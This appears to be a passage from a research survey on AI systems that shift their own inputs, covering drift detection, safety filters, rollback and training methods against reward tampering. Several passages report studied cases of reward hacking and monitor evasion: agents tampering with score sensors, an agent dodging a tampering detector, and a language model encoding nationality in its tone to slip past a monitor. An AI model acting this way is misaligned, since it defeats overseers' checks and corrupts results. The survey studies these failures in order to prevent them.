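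The occupancy detector ranked tenth of the fifteen by AUROC. Combining it with ACTI made ACTI no more accurate and delayed its alarms by almost five steps. These results are weak evidence against using occupancy to detect anomalies, because no agent in the benchmark steers itself into an unusual state, which is the situation the detector was built for. For three of the four anomalies in the main comparison, the researchers edited the recorded readings after the run had finished, so the agent never reacted to the changes. The fourth, a stuck actuator, did change where the agent went, but the fault came from outside the agent. The benchmark therefore did not test how well any of the fifteen detectors would catch an agent that steers itself into an unusual state.

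Even with a suitable test, the occupancy detector would still score pairs one at a time, so an agent that spent all its time in one small part of its normal range would pass, as the single remaining type of reader did. Detecting this requires a population test on where the agent spends its time.

Prashant and colleagues tried to cover the state-based and environment-based cases with one detector. They train several conditional autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild the next state given the current one, on transitions from the training environment. The networks make larger errors on transitions that were rare in training, whether the state is unfamiliar or the environment has changed. During use, the detector flags a transition if every network's error is above a cut-off, which is chosen from the networks' sorted errors on a separate set of normal transitions. They report up to 17% better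 detection than earlier methods on existing benchmarks.

They present the cut-off as a guarantee of detection at a chosen confidence level. Calibration on normal transitions can set how often the detector flags normal transitions, as long as those in use resemble the ones in the list, but not what share of abnormal transitions it catches. That share depends on how much larger their errors are. If an agent gradually shifts its own inputs through states that the networks rebuild well, the errors may stay below the cut-off throughout.

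### Telling auto-induced from external shift

An anomaly detector's alarm signals a change but not its cause. Wind can blow a drone over an unfamiliar town, or the drone's own policy can take it there, and a detector might give both flights the same scores. The operator needs to know the cause because it affects what to do next. Retraining can deal with external shift, but *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks* (2025) warns that when a model causes the shift, each update is likely to cause more of it, so the operator has to keep reacting.

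The most direct way to find the cause is to keep a control group. A news site could leave a random tenth of its readers on a fixed feed and give the rest its recommender. Suppose half the readers have wide interests at launch, and six months later the share is 45% in the control group and 30% among the others. The 5-point fall in the control group is an estimate of the external shift, and the 15-point gap between the groups is an estimate of the recommender's effect. With 1,000 readers measured in each group, chance would typically produce a gap of about 2 points.

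The accuracy of the estimate depends on how separate the groups are. If readers share articles with friends in the other group, or if writers start to produce more of what the recommender promotes, the control group shifts too, and the comparison understates the recommender's effect. The result is also relative to whatever influence the fixed feed has, as with Carroll and colleagues' random feed.

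Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, developed a test that doesn't need separate groups of people. They use "performative drift" for shift that a model's predictions cause and "intrinsic drift" for all other shift. Their method, called CheckerBoard, sets the model aside and hands out predictions in a fixed pattern. A bank that used it would proceed roughly as follows:

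1. Divide applicants into groups by some feature, such as income.
2. For the next 1,000 applicants, approve some groups and refuse the others, whatever their merits. Then swap the decisions, and continue in the same way.
3. For each block of 1,000, compare the mix of applicants among the first 100 with the mix among the last 100.
4. Use a statistical test to check whether the changes in the mix follow the bank's decisions.

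If approving one kind of applicant encourages similar people to apply, the mix of applicants will shift back and forth with the swaps. An external trend normally won't cause this pattern, although one that happened to move applicants between groups in step with the swaps could produce a false positive.

In simulations with 100,000 applicants or other cases per run, CheckerBoard gave false detections in 0% to 20% of runs when predictions had no effect on the data. It detected strong effects more reliably than weak ones. In one set of simulations, with 50 runs per setting, each prediction made similar cases slightly rarer. CheckerBoard detected the strongest effects in almost every run and an effect a hundred times weaker than the strongest in half of the runs. It detected an effect a thousand times weaker in only 4% of runs, which is below the 10% in which it gave a false detection when there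 was no effect.

Gower-Winter and colleagues then tested two standard drift detectors on a simple model that shifts its own data. ADWIN, which monitors the data for changes, detected the shift at all but the lowest strength and did better than CheckerBoard. But it can't distinguish performative drift from intrinsic drift, so it would raise the same alarm for an external change. DDM, which monitors the error rate for increases, failed to detect the shift in every experiment because the feedback loop sometimes made the model's predictions more accurate.

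The researchers tested CheckerBoard by adding simulated feedback to real data on loans, drinking water and credit card fraud, because they knew of no real data set with confirmed performative drift. The method worked well on the loan and water data but failed on the fraud data, where only 0.17% of transactions were fraudulent. It also requires the operator to make some wrong decisions on purpose. A shop might accept that, but a hospital could hardly refuse intensive care to every second group of patients to find out whether its model changes who arrives. A control group is easier to defend, because its members get the service they would have had without the model.

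Detection became less reliable when the model handled some of the cases and CheckerBoard handled the rest. For the model that shifted its own data, performance was already dropping when it handled a quarter of the cases. The model soon brought the data to a stable state, after which there was no change for a test to detect. The shop's sales are also steady once they have doubled, so a detector that learns what is normal from that period will treat the doubled sales as the starting point. To measure a system's influence, an operator needs to set aside the control group and save the reference data before the system goes live.

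## Whether the alarm comes in time to act

An anomaly detector that monitors inputs can raise an alarm only after an unusual input arrives. If the system's own actions produced that input, the decision that mattered came earlier, while the inputs still looked normal. Suppose a delivery drone turns off its usual road into a canyon too narrow to turn round in. At the junction, its camera images resemble thousands of earlier ones. They become unusual only inside the canyon, so the alarm comes when the drone can no longer leave.

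*Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) makes the objection precise. It counts a state-action pair as in-distribution if the pair's density in the training data is above a cut-off. A controller can choose an in-distribution action now and still reach a later state where no available action is in-distribution.

The opposing view treats anomaly detection as early warning. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, argues that powerful machine learning systems will need the kind of caution used in nuclear power plants and on aircraft carriers. Detectors would warn operators about hazards, and an alarm could also switch the system to a fail-safe policy. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) asks that a detector catch rogue AI agents "with substantial lead time". In 2026 Mittag and colleagues still called online detection the "necessary warning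 mechanism" for agents in changed conditions.

These views conflict less than they seem to. The alarm comes after the choice, but the operator only needs it to come before the last recoverable state, the last one from which some available action still leads back to safety. Recoverability is a weaker condition than reversibility. *POLAR* (2026) notes that in classical planning, an action is reversible if some sequence of later actions restores the state before it. A drone that makes an emergency landing in a field has reached safety without restoring an earlier state.

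### The time budget

An alarm on inputs is useful if

detection delay + response time < time from the first unusual input to the last recoverable state

Suppose 20 steps are available for detection and response. The fastest detector in Mittag and colleagues' benchmark, ACTI, took 11 steps on average, which leaves nine for the response. The Mahalanobis distance took 53, so its alarm would come 33 steps too late on average, even if the response were instant.

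Response time can be the larger part of the total delay. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, timed several models that could help a drone handle an anomaly. A small onboard model, which only prepares the scene for comparison with earlier ones, took 0.03 seconds. GPT-4, queried over a network and reasoning step by step, took 19 seconds. In the paper's simulation, the drone flies at about 2.5 metres per second and its controller takes ten steps per second, so the drone would travel about 47 metres, over 189 control steps, before GPT-4 answered.

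The operator needs to know what share of changes a detector catches within the 20-step budget, and an average delay doesn't show this. Suppose one detector catches nine changes in ten after two steps and the tenth after 93, while another catches nine in ten after five steps and the tenth after 486. Their average delays are 11.1 and 53.1 steps, so only the first average fits the budget. Yet both detectors catch 90% of changes with at least 15 steps to spare.

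The benchmark's averages also pool five levels of severity. ACTI's delay was 6.2 steps at the middle level, so it was probably much longer than 11 steps on the mildest anomalies. If a detector never raised an alarm, the researchers counted its delay only up to the end of the run, which makes the averages of slow detectors too low. ACTI could be faster if it averaged its score over fewer steps. With no averaging, its delay at the middle level fell from 6.2 steps to 2.2, but its AUROC fell from 0.969 to 0.929.

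At the benchmark's 5% false-alarm rate, an operator who responded to every alarm would also interrupt a normal 500-step run about 25 times. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* warns of alarm fatigue, in which frequent false alarms wear down the people who have to respond. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but uses up more of the budget.

### Four cases

If a wheeled robot rolls into an unfamiliar storeroom through an open door and can leave at any time, its budget has no fixed end, and a 53-step delay in the alarm does no harm. The objection is correct that the alarm comes after the choice, but the robot can still leave.

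An irreversible act is the opposite case. For example, a software agent pays a forged invoice that looks like every other invoice. The first unusual input may be a complaint from the real supplier weeks later, when the money is gone. The objection holds completely here, and a better input detector would not help, because it is already too late to act when the first unusual input arrives.

Whether an act is irreversible depends partly on who has to undo it. In *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026) call an agent's change to the outside world irreversible if, at the time of recovery, the agent has no operation that can restore the earlier state using the information it then has. Deleting a file is therefore irreversible for an agent that can't reach the backups, even if an administrator could restore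 it.

In a slow drift, no single step stands out, which seems to favour the objection. But a slow drift also takes longer to reach the point of no return. Suppose that point lies two standard deviations from normal on the quantity that the detector watches. The delays from the previous section, for a test tuned to the drift and compared with fixed reference data, then give these budgets, counted from the start of the drift:

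| Drift per step (standard deviations) | Steps before the alarm | Steps before the last recoverable state | Steps left for the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18 | 20 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 82 | 200 | 118 |
| 0.001 | 381 | 2,000 | 1,619 |

The fastest of these drifts is the most dangerous. The objection holds if the operator keeps updating the reference data, because the alarm may then never come. It also holds if the harm depends on something the detector doesn't measure. For example, the robot could get closer to the cliff while its speed and posture stay normal.

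When a system steers toward more familiar inputs, as a recommender does by driving away all but its most common type of reader, an alarm that checks inputs one at a time is not expected to go off at all. The objection that the alarm comes too late therefore understates the problem. For a test on the whole population, the budget is the same as for any other drift.

Using the detector in training can produce this case. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) proposes anomaly detection as a safeguard against policies that exploit a flawed reward, but warns that reinforcement learning will optimise the policy against the detector. If alarms reduce reward, training favours any behaviour that avoids them, including bad behaviour that looks normal. Changing the training to remove the original incentive is a separate remedy.

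### Checking where an action leads

A check can act earlier if it examines the action the system is about to take. But rejecting any action that is rare in the training data wouldn't stop the drone from turning at the junction, because both the junction and the turn are familiar from that data.

Kang and colleagues' Lyapunov density model also takes into account where the action leads. It assigns each state s and action a the value

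G(s, a) = max{ −log P(s, a), min over a′ of G(s′, a′) }

where P is the density of the training data, s′ is the next state and a′ is the next action. The quantity −log P is the anomaly score from the previous section. G is therefore the highest anomaly score that the agent will have to accept from now on, even if it chooses as well as possible after this step.

Suppose turning into the canyon has a density of 0.2, but every way of continuing from there eventually requires an action with a density of 0.01. Staying on the road has a density of 0.1 at every step. A plain density check with a cut-off of 0.05 allows both actions, and the canyon looks more familiar because its density is higher. G is 4.6 for the canyon and 2.3 for the road. The cut-off corresponds to a score of 3.0, so the new check allows only the road.

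Planning further ahead with the plain density check doesn't solve the problem. For any planning horizon, Kang and colleagues construct a case in which every action within the horizon is familiar and the trap lies just beyond it. Once the agent has taken the first step toward the trap, its only familiar actions lead closer to it.

The method was tested in simulations of a hopping robot, a moon lander and a patient whose blood glucose the program had to control. In all three, a planner restricted by G did better than planners restricted by plain density or by the disagreement between several learned models, each at its best threshold, and better than an unrestricted planner. With a loose threshold the hopping robot fell over, and with a strict one it stood still, which kept it in familiar states but didn't accomplish the task.

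The method assumes that an action in a given state always has the same result, and that the training data cover enough ways of staying safe. It also treats whatever is familiar as good, including crashes if the data contain many of them. A recommender under this constraint could still reduce its audience to one common type of reader, because the constraint steers it toward familiar inputs.

Other checks define failure explicitly. Where engineers can write down a robot's equations of motion, they can use a control barrier function, which *No Free Checker* (2026) describes as keeping a robot inside a set of allowed states. The function gives each allowed state a positive number, and the controller may lower that number by only a limited share per step. If the number is the distance to a cliff and the share is a fifth, a robot ten metres away may move at most two metres closer on the next step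 and, if it does, at most 1.6 metres on the one after, so it never reaches the edge. *BarrierFormer* (2026) points out that applying this limit only to the current step is short-sighted, and enforces it over a series of predicted states.

When nobody can write down equations for how a scene changes, a world model can replace them. This is a neural network that learns to predict the effect of each action. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses such a model to compute a value V, which estimates how close the robot will come to failure even if it acts as safely as it can from now on. If V is negative, the robot is predicted to fail whatever it does. Before each action, a safety filter predicts the next state. If V for that state is above a small margin, the robot takes the action. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the safest action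 it has learned.

World models can be wrong about situations they never trained on. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show a world model predicting that a car entering a forbidden zone would reappear somewhere safe. They therefore train several networks to predict the next state and treat strong disagreement between them as a failure the system should avoid. They set the disagreement threshold using normal runs held out of training.

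In one test, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. The researchers ran each filter from 1,000 starting positions:

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Ran out of time | Share filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Without the uncertainty check | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| With the uncertainty check | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
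| With a cruder uncertainty check | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The cruder check, which doesn't separate ignorance from ordinary randomness, had the fewest failures, but mostly because the robot often didn't finish. Even the best version failed once in five attempts, so it is a large improvement but far from a guarantee.

A simpler test with a simulated car compared ways of recognising danger. Checking only whether the predicted state looked normal identified 56% of the unsafe states. Checking the state together with the action identified 87%, and measuring disagreement between the networks identified 95%. The world model tends to predict ordinary-looking states even in strange situations, so an input detector can miss the danger even when it is applied to predicted future states.

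Seo and colleagues assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no unknown disturbance occurs. These assumptions are a serious limitation for a robot in a storm, but they matter less for auto-induced shift, where the system typically starts in familiar conditions and its own actions take it out of them.

### Keeping a way out open

An operator can also gain time to act by keeping the system recoverable for longer. A fallback controller takes over from the usual one when a monitor raises an alarm. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) point out in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* that many designs assume the fallback is always safe. But a drone that lands at once when its camera system fails may come down on trees or a road.

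The method uses model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller plans several steps ahead, takes the first step and plans again. At every step, it plans both the normal route and a fallback route that ends in a recovery set. The robot can safely remain in any state in this set without its learned perception system, for example by staying still on the ground. The controller changes the normal route as little as possible, but only takes steps that leave a fallback route available.

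In one simulation, an aircraft taxis along a runway while a neural network trained on clear mornings estimates its position from camera images. When rain started after 20 seconds, the network's errors grew immediately, and all 20 simulated aircraft without the fallback ran off the runway. With the method, the aircraft stayed safe with few false alarms, and calibrating the monitor took far fewer examples than training the network. The method assumes that some measurements, such as those from motion sensors, stay accurate throughout, and it needs trial runs in the new conditions to calibrate the monitor.

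AESOP, a system that Sinha and colleagues described in 2024, plans a drone's route to allow for the time needed to respond to an alarm. A fast detector raises the alarm, and a slower language model then decides whether the anomaly is dangerous and which landing site to use. The planner assumes that the language model takes at most 1.5 seconds, or 15 control steps, and keeps several recovery routes that are identical for those steps and diverge afterwards. After an alarm, the drone follows the shared part, usually slowing down, so every landing site is still within reach when the model's decision arrives.

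The drone reached the chosen site in all 500 simulated scenarios. A planner that prepared recovery routes but ignored the language model's delay succeeded in 23% of them, and one that looked for a route only after detecting the danger succeeded in 15%. The drone, detector and language model were the same in each case, so the difference came from what the planner had done before the language model answered.

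The guarantee depends on the language model answering correctly within the time limit. In simulated air-taxi flights, GPT-4 missed 11% of dangerous anomalies when it reasoned step by step and 35% when it answered immediately. Giving the model more time would require a longer shared route, which forces the drone to fly more cautiously.

Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, have the robot do the slow reasoning before the alarm. During normal operation, an image-and-language model marks possible landing places and stores their coordinates, and a language model lists general kinds of failure, such as injuring a worker. After an alarm, the robot only has to compare descriptions of its surroundings with this list and plan a route. It can therefore treat a ladder as harmless but a person on a ladder as a hazard, although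 it has never encountered an accident.

On data from a walking robot in a room under construction, this comparison had a balanced accuracy of 90% (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe scenes), compared with 87% for the best slower reasoning model. But the 90% came from the best of three text-comparison models, and the other two reached 73% and 66%. An operator who can't test the three on local data first might get worse results than with the slower model. The method also assumes that most dangers fit a short list of types.

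These controllers answer the objection most directly because they restrict choices while the inputs are still ordinary, so the alarm doesn't have to come before the bad choice. A drone that must always have a recovery route wouldn't enter the canyon, whether or not its images looked normal there. This works only for dangers considered when planning the routes. A late alarm is still a problem if a landing site has caught fire since the drone last checked it.

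### Undoing what a software agent did

A software agent's operator can delete the latest messages from its context and let it continue from an earlier point. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's context, which an operator can always cut back, from the state of the outside world, which an operator can restore only in part. For example, if an agent has sent an email, the operator can delete the message reporting this from its context, but that doesn't retrieve the email.

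El Hamraoui and colleagues base the response on what the agent did after it went off course. If it only read things and made a passing mistake, deleting the messages is enough. If a misleading document caused the drift and is still in the mailbox, the agent will probably read it again, so it also needs a note about what went wrong. If the agent changed anything outside its context, someone has to repair those changes too.

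One proposal uses a separate small model to work backward through the agent's log from the point where another detector suspects the drift began. The model lists the changes the agent made and checks the software's documentation to see which ones an inverse operation could undo. For now, the system rolls back only if the agent made no changes, and passes everything else to a person. This is cautious, but it limits automatic repair to cases that were already harmless.

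Restoring the conversation alone can make things worse, because the agent then has no record of the email and may send it again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same danger for systems that restore a saved checkpoint without recording which actions already reached the outside world. If the operator instead restores the world but not the conversation, for example by removing a file that the agent created, the context still contains a statement that the file exists. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) therefore discards such statements and keeps only lessons that apply to the next attempt. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the context and the environment together and gives the agent a memory of its earlier attempts, but it works only if the operator can save and reload the environment, as on a test machine.

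Deleted text can leave traces that still affect a model's decisions. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an audit of intermediate calculations that a model's server had kept from an abandoned line of work. These calculations changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the deleted text was no longer in the prompt.

When a change can't be undone by reloading an earlier state, the operator can only compensate for it. Canceling a hotel booking for a fee, for example, doesn't restore the earlier state but may be good enough. Systems that rely on compensation need a compensating action for each change, and that action has to succeed. They also need records of why the agent made each change. To repair the damage from the service agent that learned to trade refunds for ratings, the company would need to know which refunds the agent granted because of what it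 had learned, and it can know this only if the agent recorded the link when it acted. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-lasting memory, finds that rollback is the rarest capability among them, and that rollback of outside effects is rarer still.

The alternative is to limit irreversible actions in advance. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also cites evidence that holding outside actions in a staging buffer, where something checks them before they take effect, reduced irreversible mistakes. Actions can still be cancelled while they are held. If an agent takes a step every ten seconds, holding its payments and emails for ten minutes allows 60 more steps to detect a problem. A detector with a delay of 53 steps would then leave seven steps, or just over a minute, to cancel a payment. This helps with the forged invoice only if the agent's next inputs, or a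 check on the payment itself, reveal the problem during the hold.

Holding every action would be slow, since the agent can't receive a reply to an email that it hasn't sent. An operator can use the classes in *Revisable by Design* to decide which actions to hold. Actions that change nothing can run freely, and those with a reliable compensating action can run once the system has recorded it, so only irreversible actions need to be held. This requires somebody to classify each tool correctly, but the same tool can belong to different classes depending on its use. For example, an email that arranges a meeting is easier to correct than one that contains a password. *POLAR* checks a proposed series of tool calls against the current state before any of them runs, but it doesn't simulate the complete state that would follow, so it could miss a harmful effect that appears only in that state.

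## Training methods that remove the incentive

Recovery routes and staging buffers restrict what a system can do, but training may still reward it for reaching the states these measures guard against. Krueger and colleagues prefer to manage the incentive itself, which can discourage a whole class of strategies before anyone has identified the specific ones.

### No credit for later effects

The simplest change is myopic training, which sets the discount factor γ to 0. This works if the unwanted behaviour increases reward only at later steps, and if no outer loop reintroduces the incentive to seek that later reward.

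*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) tested a version of this in a simulated 3D building where an agent collects apples. Small apples are worth 1 point, and a large apple worth 10 is behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. The distance between two blocks in the building encodes the score the agent receives, and the agent can push the blocks. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning tampered with the blocks in 78% of episodes and collected an average of one point.

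Other agents trained with γ = 0 and received approval instead of a score for apples. Approval is a rating of how good an action is for the task as a whole, including its later consequences. These agents tampered in 18% or 26% of episodes, depending on the learning algorithm, and collected 13.4 or 9.5 points. They moved the blocks when they passed them on the way to the apples, but did not seek them out.

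Without the approval, an agent rewarded only for the apples it collects at each moment would never learn to stand on the sensor, which earns nothing by itself.

Myopic training still allows accidental shift. An article that a reader is likely to click now can harden their views whether or not the recommender is rewarded for the change.

### Ratings for actions the agent did not take

The remaining tampering happened because an action could corrupt its own rating. Decoupled approval breaks that link by having the agent draw two actions independently from the same policy at each step. The agent carries out one and asks for a rating of the other, and only that rating changes the policy.

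Suppose an agent is equally likely to work, which deserves a rating of 1, or to tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next rating. In ordinary training, working earns 1 and tampering earns 10. With decoupling, the agent is tampering half the time when a rating arrives, regardless of which action is being rated. Working therefore earns an average of 1 + 5 = 6 and tampering 0 + 5 = 5, so the agent learns to work.

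Uesato and colleagues compared the methods in the apple task, averaging two training runs for each. These are the results for the ordinary agents and for the better of the two approval algorithms:

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Myopic approval | 18% | 13.4 |
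| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with a score the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had no reason to move the blocks, so its 6% was presumably accidental, and decoupled approval matched it.

Training an agent against an anomaly detector can teach the agent to evade it. The researchers' detector caught all the tampering by an ordinary agent that it had not been trained on. But an agent trained against the detector learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

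The proof that decoupling works assumes that tampering changes every rating by the same amount. Suppose instead that tampering adds 10 only to ratings of tampering. If the agent tampers with probability p, ratings of tampering average 10p and ratings of working still average 1, so the agent learns to tamper whenever p starts above a tenth. Uesato and colleagues suspect that their method would still work in such cases if the harmful actions are rare enough at the start, but they have not proved it.

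The agent scored only about 7% below the agent with the incorruptible score, but providing the feedback could be a much larger burden. A neural network trained on the true scores supplied the approval over roughly 100 million steps. A human rater would have to judge actions whose results never happened, which is harder than judging what the agent did.

### Approval that carries the foresight

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, applied myopic training with approval to language models. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. The agent's reward at each step is

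immediate reward + the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later

and training passes no credit back from later steps. The overseer makes the estimate without seeing what the action led to. The agent can therefore learn long plans, but only from steps whose usefulness the overseer can see.

MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which several actions together earn a high reward in an unwanted way and no single action would be enough. In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem, which then became part of its input when it wrote a program to pass them. An overseer checked that the test cases were correct but not that they covered the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial test cases and then a program that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it scored lower on its own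 test cases and higher on a separate set of good ones, although the researchers gave both methods the same feedback.

In another test, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always matched the right answer and cash flow matched it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored almost perfectly and almost never triggered the monitor. It described the same finances more warily when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh, and later used the tone to decide. The model trained with MONA scored roughly 70%, the most possible from cash flow alone, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

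The researchers once reversed the monitor's sign by mistake, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary model still avoided them. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began. The monitor may therefore have contributed little to the concealment.

The last test is a small grid called Camera Dropbox, in which the agent should push one block into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a block going in, so an agent that first obstructs the camera can score twice. Agents with long horizons learned to do this, but fully myopic agents did not. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to finish the task.

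MONA fails if the approval depends on real outcomes. In the loan task, the researchers tried computing the approval by having a frozen copy of the model finish the task and scoring its decision. The agent learned to signal the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary, the frozen copy detected the signal, and the cheating returned. The overseer has to judge whether the step looks like a good idea.

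Even with good approval, MONA has two limits. An agent can still cheat within a single step, as some of the models did by writing programs that just listed the expected answers. An overseer also won't approve a step whose point they can't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. MONA would probably not have found it. An agent trained with MONA can still exceed its teachers, though. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the return a given expert would get from the next state onward, an ideally trained agent does at least as well as that expert from every state.

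Heath (2026) began a small follow-up experiment, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, by checking the data that the original team had released. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%, while agents trained with MONA never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9%. This check confirms the published contrast but involved no new training.

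Heath then replaced the exact approval with approval from simple classifiers that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour. The best run had no cheating, but the agent behaved as intended in only 11.9% of episodes. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so the lack of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The low success rate is equally weak evidence that the method is useless, because the agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had a single run.

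### Scoring only the permitted paths

MONA limits the credit an agent gets for all later effects. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) removes credit only for effects that come through chosen parts of the world, called delicate states. These are states that are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. A reader's tastes are an example, since few people would want to specify which tastes a news site should produce.

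The method starts from a causal influence diagram and removes the arrows that lead from the system's actions to the delicate state, such as users' tastes. During training, each action is scored as if it had all its usual effects, except that tastes develop as they would have under some default action.

The earlier recommender with γ = 0.9 can show a reader their usual articles or a sensational one that narrows their tastes. Suppose it can also show a practical guide that doesn't change their tastes but makes them visit 10% more often from then on.

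| First article | Chance of a click now | Later effect | Myopic score | Full return | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 60% | None | 0.60 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Sensational | 50% | Later clicks rise to 80% | 0.50 | 7.7 | 5.9 |
| Practical guide | 55% | Visits rise by a tenth | 0.55 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

Only the path-specific recommender shows the guide. It still plans ahead and accepts a small loss now, but it gets no credit for the 80% click rate, because in its modified world the reader keeps clicking 60% of the time.

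Farquhar and colleagues tested this on Krueger's simulated news site with 100 random seeds. They treated tastes as delicate and readers' loyalty as open to influence, and changed the score that the outer loop used to select recommenders. They tried three stand-ins for the undisturbed tastes: the tastes at the start, the tastes that random recommendations would have produced, and a simple rule for how tastes drift. All three slowed the drift in tastes with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and left the drift in loyalty alone, as intended. Training took less than 15% longer. (Context swapping, by comparison, reduced drift early on but increased it later.)

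Tastes still drifted a good deal, since even random recommendations change the simulated readers. An accurate recommender changes them faster because it keeps showing the same topic. Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the state is also stable, meaning that influence without an incentive is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since people already withstand pressure from many directions. They know of no way to prove that a state is stable, though an example can show that it isn't.

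The method also needs a correct causal diagram, some way to observe tastes, and usually a simulator. Experiments on readers can't measure the score beyond a single step, because no real reader can both make the visits that follow one article and have the tastes that would have followed another.

### Forecasts that nobody reads

For a system that only makes predictions, there is a way to obtain the undisturbed world for real. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, were concerned with a hypothetical, very capable system that answers questions and might word its answers so as to manipulate the people who read them. Their counterfactual oracle works like this:

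1. The system writes down its forecast.
2. With a small probability, an erasure event occurs, and nobody ever sees the forecast. An automatic program waits for the outcome and rewards the system for accuracy.
3. Otherwise the system shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the forecast.

The reward is I·S(F, o), where I is 1 if the forecast is erased before anyone reads it and 0 otherwise, and S scores the forecast o against the outcome F. S is a proper scoring rule, one whose expected value is highest when the forecast equals the average outcome. Only unread forecasts are rewarded, so the wording can't affect the reward. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same result with a diagram of two parallel worlds, in which no path leads from the actual world to the reward.

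Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody read the forecast, the companies earned from 0 to 25. If people read it, a company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. The error fell to zero on forecasts that nobody read, but not on those that people read. For example, a company that would have earned 6 got a forecast of 6 and, once people read it, earned 7.8.

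If the network had retrained on published forecasts, as the shop did, it would have settled on a forecast of 10.5. That forecast would be accurate because publishing it raises the profit by 75%. The counterfactual forecast is off by 30% once published, but it changes the company's profit much less and its meaning is clearer.

When a forecast is a warning, people usually want to know what would happen if no one read it. A septic shock model trained this way would estimate a patient's risk if doctors did not act on its warning, and it would not lose accuracy when they did. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the general point that a forecast of danger should prompt people to prevent what it predicts.

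Whenever an erasure occurs, somebody must go without the forecast, which is acceptable for forecasts of company profits but hard to defend for forecasts of septic shock. A proposed variant puts the erasures only in the world model that the system plans with, so no real forecast is lost, but the answers then depend on how good that model is. The original design also learns slowly. If one forecast in a hundred goes unread, the system learns nothing from 99% of the outcomes. It also requires a scoring program that nobody can manipulate, and a rule against asking a second system the same question after an erasure, since people would read that answer instead.

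### Leaving inputs alone and preserving them

A system with no incentive to change its inputs differs from one with an incentive to keep them as they are. Farquhar and colleagues (2022) illustrate the first kind with a small game in which an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1 and the short route gives 10, but a person is standing on the short route, and the agent can push them into the river.

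An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and earns 10. An agent trained with a path-specific objective, which treats the person's position as delicate, takes the long way. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, it takes the short way. It won't use the person's position as a means to its goal, but it responds when that position changes.

An agent rewarded for keeping the person's position constant would also avoid pushing them. But if the person wanted to step aside, the agent could gain reward by stopping them. Likewise, a recommender rewarded for preserving its readers' tastes could gain reward by hiding a persuasive article. The safe-shift penalty and other rewards for matching a reader's original tastes carry some of this risk.

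Removing the incentive protects less against side effects than against deliberate steering. The ice-cream agent, for example, gets no credit for avoiding an accidental shove. Operators should remove the incentive if they are worried about deliberate steering, but preventing careless side effects requires a penalty or a limit on the agent's actions.

### Who accepts the price

Much auto-induced shift is desirable, as with the collision alarm and the tutor. A training method that removed every incentive to affect later inputs would also remove the reason to plan for these desirable shifts.

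Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA loses brilliant moves that people can't understand, both for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate and where even rare, disguised failures would be intolerable. They advised against MONA for the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring, because developers could still notice and fix most reward hacking. In the 2022 paper, a lower measured reward is not a flaw, because the designers never believed that the reward captured everything they cared about.

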